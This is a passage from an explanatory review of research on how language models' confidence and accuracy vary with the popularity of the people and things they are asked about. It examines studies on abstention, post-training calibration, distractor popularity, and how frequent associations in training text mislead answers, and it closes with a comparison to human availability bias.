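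| Overconfidence, in points | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | 21 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 41 | 47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 | 52 | 65 |

These sets also contain different kinds of questions, and one about a player's birthplace may be harder than one about a film's director for reasons unrelated to fame. But the researchers also found within the sets that accuracy rose faster than confidence as the entity in the question became more popular, which narrowed the gap between them.

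They also found that in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, the entity's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. This does not show that fame raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy, though it seems to, because a correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, not how steeply. Confidence can rise a little with almost every step in popularity, which produces a strong correlation. Accuracy can rise much more and still have a weaker correlation, because each answer is either right or wrong.

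The size of the gaps is less certain than the trend. Ni and colleagues averaged token probabilities, which may have exaggerated overconfidence about obscure entities if the answers to questions about them tend to be long or unusual names.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, found a similar result using models' stated confidence. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large, recommended films, toys and local businesses. Each model saw 30 items from a user's history, then recommended ten more and stated its confidence in each. A recommendation counted as correct if the item existed in the catalog.

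Almost all the recommended films existed (97–99%), but the models' average confidence in them was only 78–86%. Only 39–51% of the recommended toys, most of which were obscure products, existed in the catalog, and the models were overconfident about them by 24–43 percentage points. Average confidence was between 67% and 86% across all 12 combinations of model and catalog, so whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended mainly on its accuracy.

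Ravikumar also compared recommendations for users who had chosen a popular toy with those for users who had chosen an unpopular one. The share of recommended toys that existed fell from 52% to 28% for Mistral Large and from 50% to 40% for Claude, while the models' confidence hardly changed. Expected calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for Mistral and from 0.24 to 0.35 for Claude. However, the comparison did not sort results by the popularity of the recommended toys. Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how good a recommendation was instead of estimating whether the toy existed. If so, their confidence stayed flat partly because of how the prompt asked for it.

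### Declining to answer

Abstention is another measure of confidence, because declining to answer in effect signals low confidence. In *Head-to-Tail*, an early study of popularity, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote roughly 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general topics, and told models to reply "unsure" when not confident. They ranked entities by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The most popular group, the head, contained only 767 films, while the least popular, the tail, contained 7.5 million.

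| | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6% | 39% | 55% |

GPT-4 declined to answer far more often when the entity was obscure, but Llama 2 declined about equally often for obscure and famous entities. Even so, when GPT-4 did answer, it was wrong more often about obscure (tail) entities than famous (head) ones, at 46% versus 37%. For Llama 2, the figures were 86% and 65%.

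When GPT-4 did not give the right answer, it guessed 39% of the time for entities in the head (23 of 60 points) and 20% of the time for those in the tail (16 of 81). It was thus about twice as likely to guess when it lacked a fact about a famous entity, even though its answers about obscure entities were less reliable. This matches the invented example and fits the idea that a familiar name makes a model less likely to refuse. Llama 2 does not show this pattern, since it guessed 36% of the time in the head and 41% in the tail.

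*Beyond Questions* tested newer models than GPT-4 and Llama 2 (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout), and the effect of popularity still depended on the model. The models chose which facts to give, so they could avoid errors more easily than in *Head-to-Tail*, where the researchers chose the questions.

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 recent models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some concerned things a model had almost no way of knowing, such as the color of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. Others asked for exact words from well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model, was slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts but severely overconfident about the exact words. Familiarity with the books may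 have misled it. But it was also severely overconfident on questions about physical scenes, which did not depend on any famous entity, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every kind of question. Familiarity is therefore only one possible explanation, and better models may avoid the problem.

### People absent from the training text

It is hard to know what a real training corpus contains about an obscure person. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training small models (44 million parameters) on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and no attribute could be inferred from the others.

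The models learned in three phases:

1. They learned how common each value was in the population, such as the share of people born in each city.
2. Their performance stayed level for a time. They knew the population shares but almost nothing about individuals.
3. They learned which attributes belonged to which person.

During the level phase, the models correctly followed the base rates. But as soon as they began to learn about individuals, they confidently predicted wrong attributes for the 16,000 people in the test who were absent from the training text.

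The evidence for overconfidence comes from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose people are equally likely to come from any of 100 cities. A model that gives each city 1% has an average loss of 4.6. If it gives 50% to one arbitrary city and divides the rest equally, its average loss rises to about 5.2, because the favored city is wrong 99% of the time. A model with no information about a person can't do better on average than by giving each city its share of the population. A loss higher than this therefore means the model has moved probability toward particular answers without good reason.

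The models were still less confident about the absent people than about people in the training text, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy. Under the theory of facts seen once, a model can stay calibrated by spreading its guesses over all possible answers. Zucchet and colleagues' models had learned to do almost exactly this, but stopped as they acquired knowledge about the people in the training text.

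They expect the problem to grow if a model of fixed size stores more people, because new names become harder to distinguish from stored ones. Gradually adding people during training barely changed the overconfidence, which counts against the idea that it arose only because the models were trained repeatedly on the same people.

The main comparison is between people who appeared repeatedly in the model's training data and people who never appeared in it. Obscure real people often fall between these extremes. In another run, 8,000 celebrities appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people. The model predicted the celebrities' attributes correctly, but only about half of the other people's attributes. Having partial knowledge of a person may affect confidence differently than having none.

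### What post-training does to calibration

Zucchet and colleagues' result comes from pretraining on a narrow kind of text. Post-training may matter more for the models people use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pretrained models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

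The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. For example, the study's tables give three different counts of confident errors for the same pretrained Llama model: 23, 38 and 63. The tables are also inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

To see which stage of post-training was responsible, the researchers examined Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model on example replies. Preference training then makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that an automatic checker accepts.

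| After this stage | Right with at least 95% confidence | Wrong with at least 95% confidence | Share of these confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became about 14 times as common, partly because the model gave about four times as many confident answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 4% after pretraining to 13% after the last stage. Good calibration at this level of confidence requires an error rate of 4%.

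Huang and colleagues attribute much of this to the mathematics of preference training. For each pair of replies, the training loss is

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵝᵐ))

where m is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and β is a positive constant. When βm is 2, the loss is 0.127. When it is 4, the loss is 0.018. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to widen it. Whether the preferred reply is true makes no difference. However, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the formula does not show how far the effect spreads to questions outside the preference data.

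Training a model with rewards for correct answers can also make its token probabilities differ from its accuracy. In the invented basketball league, a model that knows nothing about the individual players earns the most reward by always answering "Los Angeles". This training would push the probability of that answer toward 100%, although it is right only 8% of the time. Pretraining would penalize this, because the model would give too little probability to the other cities.

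The effect extends to agreement between repeated answers. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. A measure based on this agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models, but only 0.51, almost chance, after post-training.

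Stated confidence may be less distorted than token probabilities. In the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare them, it was usually slightly better calibrated. All three models were post-trained, so the comparison does not show whether post-training improved or worsened the calibration of their stated confidence.

Post-training affects some entities more than others. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on PopQA were most common for entities with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. This range is too wide to locate the peak precisely, but a peak below the most famous entities is plausible because models make fewer errors about those.

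When Mistral-7B gave a confident wrong answer about the obscure entities in PopQA, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked 42nd among the possible tokens, so these errors were usually not near misses. On TriviaQA, which asks about more common knowledge, the correct first token typically ranked sixth, and the model often had the right answer among its leading alternatives.

### How often current models guess

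The most recent comparisons across leading models measure guessing instead of confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, partly because ordinary tests do not penalize wrong answers and so encourage models to guess. The firm calculates a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

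If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the same firm, reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

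Such large differences suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

A model can have a high rate of guessing on the questions it doesn't answer correctly and still give few wrong answers overall. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gets about 6% of all questions wrong. A model that answers half correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gets about the same share wrong. The rate also does not measure how confident the model was in its guesses.

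These published rates do not separate famous entities from obscure ones. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4's rate on the same measure was twice as high for famous entities as for obscure ones, and a single rate for a current model could hide a similar difference.

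## Experiments that vary frequency and hold the question fixed

Even separate rates for famous and obscure entities would not show that frequency causes the difference. Questions about obscure entities may also be harder for other reasons, and their answer keys tend to contain more mistakes, which can make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 60% of obscure questions correctly with 60% confidence. If the answer key marks one in ten of its right answers as wrong, its measured accuracy is 54%, and it appears overconfident by 6 points.

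An experiment can avoid these problems by keeping the question or fact the same and changing only how familiar the names are or how often they appear in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues tested accuracy this way by deleting documents and retraining their model. Later experiments reversed the order of two names, replaced the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, or controlled how often invented people appeared in the training text. Most measured which answer a model preferred, which is only indirect evidence about whether its confidence was too high.

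### One fact in two orders

A study by He and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model from Ai2, on relationships that hold in both directions. The study used pairs of spouses, siblings, twin towns and neighboring places in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other less often. The model answered the same yes-or-no question about each pair in both orders. For example, it had to say whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego.

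For spouses, the order made a large difference when one partner was obscure:

| Mentions of the less famous spouse | "Yes" with the famous name first | "Yes" with the other name first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 26 points |
| 1,000–10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 18 points |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 9 points |

When both names appeared more than 100,000 times, the model answered yes for about 67% of the couples in either order. The gap didn't depend on which spouse Wikidata lists first.

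Other relations gave weaker results. Where one name had fewer than 1,000 mentions, the gap was 11 points for siblings and 7 for twin towns, and neighboring places showed no significant gap. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern there, answering yes to 46% of pairs with the obscure place first and 41% with the famous place first. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar reversal.

Every statement in the test was true, and He and colleagues counted each "yes" as a sign that the model recognized the fact. But a model may answer "yes" more readily when a question opens with a famous name, whether or not the fact is true. The result for two famous spouses cannot rule this out, because both orders open with a famous name. Asking the same questions about false marriages would test for this bias. If putting the famous name first also raised the "yes" rate by 26 points for false marriages, the gap would be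 due to a bias toward "yes" rather than a difference in knowledge.

The scoring could have magnified such a bias. The researchers used up to six names for each entity, making up to 36 versions of each question, and counted a fact as recognized if the model answered yes to any version. Suppose a model has learned nothing about certain marriages and answers yes to each version 2% of the time with the famous name first and 1% of the time with the obscure name first. With 36 versions and independent answers, it would answer yes at least once for 52% of the marriages with the famous name first and 30% with the obscure name first. Answers to similar questions are not independent, so the magnification would be smaller, but a slight bias could still produce a substantial gap.

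He and colleagues suggest that famous entities appear more often as the subject of a sentence, so the model has mostly read these facts with the famous name first. They did not count how often the facts appear in each order. If they are right, the relevant frequency is how often the model has read the sentence, and either person's fame matters only indirectly.

The experiment recorded only which answer the model chose, so a "yes" with a probability of 51% counted the same as one with 99%. The gap therefore shows that a famous name in first position can change a model's answer, but not that it makes the model overconfident.

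### Popular and unpopular wrong options

PopMCQ, the multiple-choice test from Abdallah and colleagues, keeps the question and the correct answer fixed and changes the distractors, which are the wrong options. The researchers took 12,210 questions from four existing sets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each. They then measured the popularity of these answers by Wikipedia page views and built six sets of options for every question. These are the average results for 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters:

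| Distractors | Accuracy | Correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the correct answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the correct answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | −0.57 |
| Three less popular than the correct answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
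| The most popular one and two of the least popular, with "None of the above" correct | 14.5% | −0.48 |

Abdallah and colleagues treat the strong negative correlation with popular distractors as evidence that models favor popular options, but the correlation would be strongly negative for any model that makes mistakes. Every distractor in this condition is more popular than the correct answer, so a wrong choice is always more popular than the right one. If the four options are ranked from 1 to 4 by popularity, a program that chose at random would produce a correlation of about −0.77.

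The models' results confirm that this correlation is a poor measure of bias. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Falcon-7B answered 26% correctly with popular distractors, barely above chance, and had a correlation of −0.87. Phi-4 answered 53% correctly and had almost the same correlation, −0.86.

The study also reports that models choose "popular but wrong answers 66% of the time" in this condition. That figure is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which got 69% of the MuSiQue questions wrong. The paper defines the measure as the share of choices that fall on the two most popular options. For each of the 22 models tested on MuSiQue, this share and the accuracy add up to between 95% and 97%, so the measure adds little information beyond the error rate.

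Accuracy is a fairer comparison because the question and the correct answer stay the same. On average, accuracy was slightly higher with popular distractors (43.8%) than with unpopular ones (43.3%). It should have been lower if popular distractors drew models away from the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's two scores on MuSiQue were nearly the same, at 42.0% and 41.8%. On EntityQuestions, the largest of the four sets, 19 of the 22 models did better with popular distractors. Phi-4, for example, scored 73% with them and 57% with unpopular ones.

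These results don't rule out an attraction to popular options, because the distractors also differ in plausibility. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a world-famous name may have so little to do with the question that a model can easily eliminate it. This could offset an attraction to famous names. When the correct answer was named, accuracy was lowest with the most popular distractor and two of medium popularity, which would be hard to explain if popularity alone determined how tempting an option is.

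The condition with unpopular distractors also has a flaw. When a question had too few wrong answers that were less popular than the correct one, the researchers used the random distractors instead. This probably happened often, since most correct answers were obscure. On MuSiQue, the options models chose in this condition were slightly more popular on average than the correct answers, which would be impossible if the correct answer were always the most popular option. The comparison therefore understates any real difference between popular and unpopular distractors, in either direction.

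Five models that the researchers tested separately, most of them through commercial services, seem to provide better evidence of an attraction to popular options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% on MuSiQue with popular distractors and 67.3% with unpopular ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%. With 874 questions, gaps of about 9 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But the correct answer should be the least popular option, so a model's accuracy with popular distractors and the share of times it chose one of the two most popular options should total no more than 100%. Claude reportedly chose one of those two options 50.5% of the time, which brings its total to 109%, and Gemini's total is 107.5%. Either the researchers built the options differently for these models or some figures are wrong, so the result is weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

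Questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" allow another comparison, because all three names are wrong. In the paper's breakdown, models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time, the most popular name 34% of the time, and the two unpopular names a combined 55% of the time, or about 27% each. Models therefore modestly preferred the popular name, which the design does not guarantee. However, GPT-4o rated popular distractors as slightly more plausible than unpopular ones, which could account for some of the preference.

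### What happens to confidence in PopMCQ

PopMCQ also measured confidence, as the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen option. An appendix shows the gap between confidence and accuracy on MuSiQue, with popularity on a scale where the most popular option in each question scores 1:

| Popularity of the chosen option | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 52.6% | 46.4% |
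| 0.3 to 0.7 | 57.2% | 56.5% |
| Above 0.7 | 52.4% | 3.5% |

According to the appendix text, these results come from the condition with popular distractors. The most popular option is always wrong in that condition, so accuracy in the last row must be close to zero, however well calibrated the model normally is. Only the confidence column could reveal an effect of popularity, and confidence is about the same for the most and least popular choices.

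A better test is to compare each model's overconfidence on the same questions with popular and unpopular distractors. The appendices list accuracy and confidence for every model, which gives these averages over the 22 models:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions, popular distractors | 51.0% | 59.1% | 8.0 points |
| EntityQuestions, unpopular distractors | 44.6% | 55.2% | 10.6 points |
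| MuSiQue, popular distractors | 36.9% | 54.3% | 17.4 points |
| MuSiQue, unpopular distractors | 36.5% | 52.3% | 15.8 points |

With popular distractors, models were less overconfident on EntityQuestions and slightly more overconfident on MuSiQue. Confidence was 2 to 4 points higher with popular distractors on both datasets, but on EntityQuestions accuracy rose by more. The substituted random distractors may again hide part of the difference, but these results give no consistent sign that popular wrong options make models more overconfident.

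The appendices also show that on EntityQuestions with popular distractors, 21 of the 22 models tended to be less confident when they chose a more popular option. With unpopular distractors, all 22 tended to be more confident when they did. Popular choices were wrong with popular distractors and usually right with unpopular ones, so the models' confidence followed correctness more than popularity.

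### Errors on questions a model can answer

Abdallah and colleagues argue that popular distractors mislead models even on questions they can answer correctly. Five models first answered the MuSiQue questions without seeing any options. On the questions each had answered correctly, the models then chose the correct option only 52% of the time when the distractors were popular. In 99.8% of their errors, they chose an option more popular than the correct one.

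The 99.8% again follows from the design, since every wrong option was more popular. The low accuracy would be better evidence if the models had done well on the same questions with unpopular distractors, but the study does not report that comparison. Gemma-2-9B's results suggest another explanation. It chose the right option on 33.5% of the questions it had answered correctly without options, and on 33.6% of all the questions. Being able to produce the answer apparently did not help it choose the right letter, which would be a problem with how the model handles multiple-choice questions, regardless of how popular the options are.

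The paper also reports that in 29% of the errors with popular distractors, the same model answered correctly with unpopular ones, and it gives this as evidence that the errors do not come from missing knowledge alone. However, changing the options can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and the reported accuracies show how often this happened.

On EntityQuestions, the models were wrong with popular distractors but right with unpopular ones in 14.2% of cases, and the reverse was true in 20.6%. Their accuracy with unpopular distractors was 44.6%, so they were right both times in 30.4% of cases. On MuSiQue, the two kinds of change were almost equally common, at 17.4% and 17.7%. Replacing the distractors changed many answers, but popular distractors did not cause more errors than they prevented.

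### Choosing between two scientists

A model may have learned every fact it needs and still choose the wrong person because another association is stronger. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. It may choose Einstein, whom the description rules out, because text so often connects him with relativity.

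Their theory describes this as a competition between two paths to an answer. Each path starts with a key, which is a cue in the prompt such as the mention of relativity. The key leads to a task, which is the relation the model retrieves, such as who formulated the theory. The frequency of a path is the key's share of all keys in the corpus, multiplied by how often that key goes with that task. The odds of the wrong answer are then at least roughly:

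P(wrong) ÷ P(right) = (frequency of wrong path ÷ frequency of right path) × (P(wrong) on wrong path ÷ P(right) on right path)

Suppose the key for the wrong path makes up 2% of all keys and goes with its task 90% of the time, so the path has a frequency of 1.8%. The key for the right path makes up 1% of all keys and goes with its task 20% of the time, so that path has a frequency of 0.2%. If each path always produces its own answer, the odds favor the wrong answer 9 to 1, so the model gives it a probability of 90%.

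The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Only the two keys and their two tasks carry any real weight.
- Nothing else in the prompt shifts the weight from one path to the other.
- Each path almost always leads to its own answer, and the wrong path is at least as confident as the right one.

The theory relies mainly on the assumption that nothing else in the prompt matters. In terms of Bayes' rule, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1, so the model's confidence depends only on the frequency prior, even though the prompt contains evidence that settles the question. The theory thus assumes most of what an experiment would need to show. Hu and colleagues describe the assumption as a special case and also give a weaker version, in which evidence in the prompt can shift the odds by a limited factor. In the example, a factor of 3 would reduce the odds of the wrong answer from 9 to 3, or a probability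 of 75%. With a factor of 20, the model would assign a higher probability to the right answer.

To test the theory, the researchers built ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both and adds a fact that rules one out. Two separate questions check whether the model knows the relevant facts about each scientist.

| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong when both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known |
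|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
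| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |

The models therefore made many errors despite being able to state the relevant facts when asked directly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst was wrong on 3.4% of the questions. The models could evidently understand the descriptions and apply the deciding fact, so most of the difficulty was in recalling that fact when it was needed. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek greatly, perhaps because it let them recall the facts about each candidate before choosing. Gemini's low error rates are harder to interpret because it helped write the questions.

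In all eight configurations, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as was the case in 61% of the questions. Fame was judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Claude with low thinking was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% of the time otherwise. This counts against a simple tendency to choose whoever is more famous. However, models also have more information about famous scientists, which makes them easier to rule out and may hide some bias toward famous names.

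Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant associations are more specific, such as those between a scientist and a prize or institution. They did not measure how often these associations appear in training text, so ScientistQA shows that models fail to use facts they know, but not that frequency is the reason.

The researchers found similar errors when they tested models on 500 everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Error rates in the full test ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The misleading cues came from a database of words that people associate with one another, so this test did not measure corpus frequency either.

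The main ScientistQA results cover which answers models choose, but a further test with Llama 3.1 8B gives some evidence about confidence. Methods that estimate confidence from differences between repeated answers separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58, or 0.52 to 0.59 on questions where the model knew both facts. Confidence measured this way was therefore almost useless for detecting the errors, whatever their cause.

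### Controlled exposure to invented people

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, developed the same theory further and tested frequency directly. In one of their examples, a model must choose whether a description fits Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The description mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and states that the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway. They suggest that the record label may be more strongly associated with Clapton in the training text.

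Their formula gives the words of the question a role that the earlier one left out:

odds of the right answer ∝ (frequency of right key ÷ frequency of wrong key) × (how strongly the question goes with the right key ÷ how strongly it goes with the wrong key)

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the keys' frequencies as the prior odds and the wording of the question as the evidence. But both terms come from the training text, so a fact the two musicians share, such as their record label, favors whichever one the corpus mentions with it more often, when it should favor neither.

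An analysis of ScientistQA found such associations behind right answers as well as wrong ones. When the researchers neutralized a single keyword, such as the name of a prize, the preference between the two candidates shifted by an average of 0.45 in log-probability per token for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Keywords shifted the preference in opposite directions more often for wrong answers (19% of keyword pairs) than for right ones (14%). Tong and colleagues also use keyword removal to detect errors, but a strong association with one candidate does not by itself mean that the model has made a mistake.

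To test whether exposure causes these preferences, they gave three existing models further training on 50 pairs of invented people. The models could not have read about these people before, as with the invented biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used. Each pair shared four facts, and a fifth distinguished the two people. A dose between 0 and 1 set how unevenly the training text presented one of the shared facts. The researchers reversed the arrangement for the other person, so a preference for one of the names cannot explain the result.

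They then measured how much the preference between the two people changed with the fact in the prompt. A higher number means a stronger preference for the person whom the training text had linked with that fact more often. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
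| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The preference rose with every increase in dose in all three models. This is good evidence that reading a fact more often about one person makes a model favor that person when the fact comes up. But the size of the effect varied tenfold between models. The figures are differences in log-probability per token, so at the highest dose the per-token odds between the candidates changed by a factor of about 1.76 in Ministral-3, 1.26 in Qwen2.5 and 1.07 in Llama-3.2.

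The experiment used token probabilities to measure a relative preference, not calibration, so it does not show whether the change made any model overconfident or changed its final answer. A shift toward the more frequent person would be correct if the question came from the same text, because a description that mentions the fact would more often be about that person. The shift is an error when the shared fact outweighs information that rules the person out, or when users' questions do not follow the corpus frequencies.

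The experiment also varied how often a particular association appeared in the training text, not how famous a person was overall. This fits the ScientistQA result, where specific associations seemed to matter more than fame, and Ni and colleagues' finding that confidence in wrong answers about films and songs rose with co-occurrence. But the experiment updated only the last four blocks of layers in each model, so the effect could differ when the imbalance is present throughout pretraining.

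### When fine-tuning reverses the preference

Fine-tuning can make a model favor a rare answer over a common one. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) gives the example of Marat Makhmutov, who was born in Moscow. A pretrained model gave his birthplace correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on birthplace questions in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer five times, and it changed its answer to Baku.

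Kazemi and colleagues call this frequency shock. A model initially gives Baku a much lower probability than Moscow, so training on the two equally often raises Baku's probability by far more. Suppose the model starts with 30% for Moscow and 2% for Baku on an average birthplace question. To match training data in which each is the answer half the time, Moscow's probability has to rise by a factor of about 1.7 and Baku's by a factor of 25. If the model had initially given Moscow 40% and Baku 5% for Makhmutov, the same factors would put Baku ahead by almost two to one.

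The researchers tested the effect with T5 XXL, a model from Google, by varying how closely the frequencies of answers in the fine-tuning data matched those in the test:

| Correlation between answer frequencies in training and test | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 35.2% | 51.9% |
| 0.30 | 35.2% | 43.6% |
| −0.02 | 19.5% | 18.0% |

The first two rows use the same test questions. In the second, most of the fine-tuning data came from a set in which all the answers to a given kind of question were equally common, which removed about half of the improvement. Balancing the data so that rare answers appear as often as common ones can therefore make a model less accurate, because it loses useful information about base rates. In the last row, the model also had to give answers that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy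 overall.

The study measured which answer the model ranked highest, not how confident it was. It does show that later training, here on about 30,000 examples, can weaken or reverse a preference for common answers learned in pretraining. The direction of the change depends on how the new frequencies compare with the model's existing predictions. The dose experiment also added its text after pretraining, so its slopes may overstate the effect of the same imbalance spread across a whole corpus.

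## Human availability bias and models' judgements of how common things are

Uneven training text might also distort a model's estimates of how common things are in the world, such as the share of deaths from plane crashes. Psychologists often attribute similar errors in people to the availability heuristic, and some researchers apply this explanation to language models. The human evidence is more mixed than most summaries suggest, and only part of the explanation clearly applies to models.

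### Judging frequency by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone estimating the local divorce rate may think of acquaintances who have divorced, and give a higher figure if several come to mind quickly. Judging frequency this way usually works, because people remember frequent events better than rare ones. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, point out that availability is not in itself a bias. It misleads people only when ease of recall is a poor guide to frequency.

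To create such a case, Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names and played them at one name every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor were among the very famous, and William Fulbright and Lana Turner were among the less famous.

Some listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, which on average included 12.3 of the 19 very famous names (about 65%) and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones (42%). Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

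Some people recalled the names and others judged their frequency, so the experiment shows that fame raised both recall and judged frequency, but not that easier recall caused the wrong judgments. Listeners could have given famous names more weight without trying to remember any.

In a further experiment, people made a similar error about how often two things appear together. Listeners heard 20 pairs of words, each two or three times, and then judged how often each pair had appeared. They rated related pairs, such as "knife" and "fork", as more frequent than unrelated pairs, such as "head" and "fork", although the two kinds were equally frequent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people use the strength of an association to judge how often two things have occurred together. The association between "knife" and "fork" came from earlier experience, so it did not indicate how often the pair appeared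 in this list.

Familiarity can also mislead people about individual facts. In 1989, the psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues had participants read the names of unknown people. A day later, the participants mistook these names for famous ones more often than they did unknown names they had not read. This is called the false fame effect, and it presumably occurred because the names felt familiar but the participants had forgotten where they had seen them.

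People also have feelings of knowing, the sense that they know an answer they cannot recall. These feelings are often accurate, but Bennett Schwartz and Janet Metcalfe found in 1992 that making the cue more familiar strengthened the feeling without making the answer easier to recall. This is probably the closest human parallel to a model that is too confident about Dante's landlord because Dante's name is common in its training data.

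### When recognition is a good guide

In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer argue that relying on recognition is often sensible. Under their recognition heuristic, a person who recognizes only one of two cities infers that it has the larger population. This works because newspapers mention large cities more often, so people are more likely to recognize their names.

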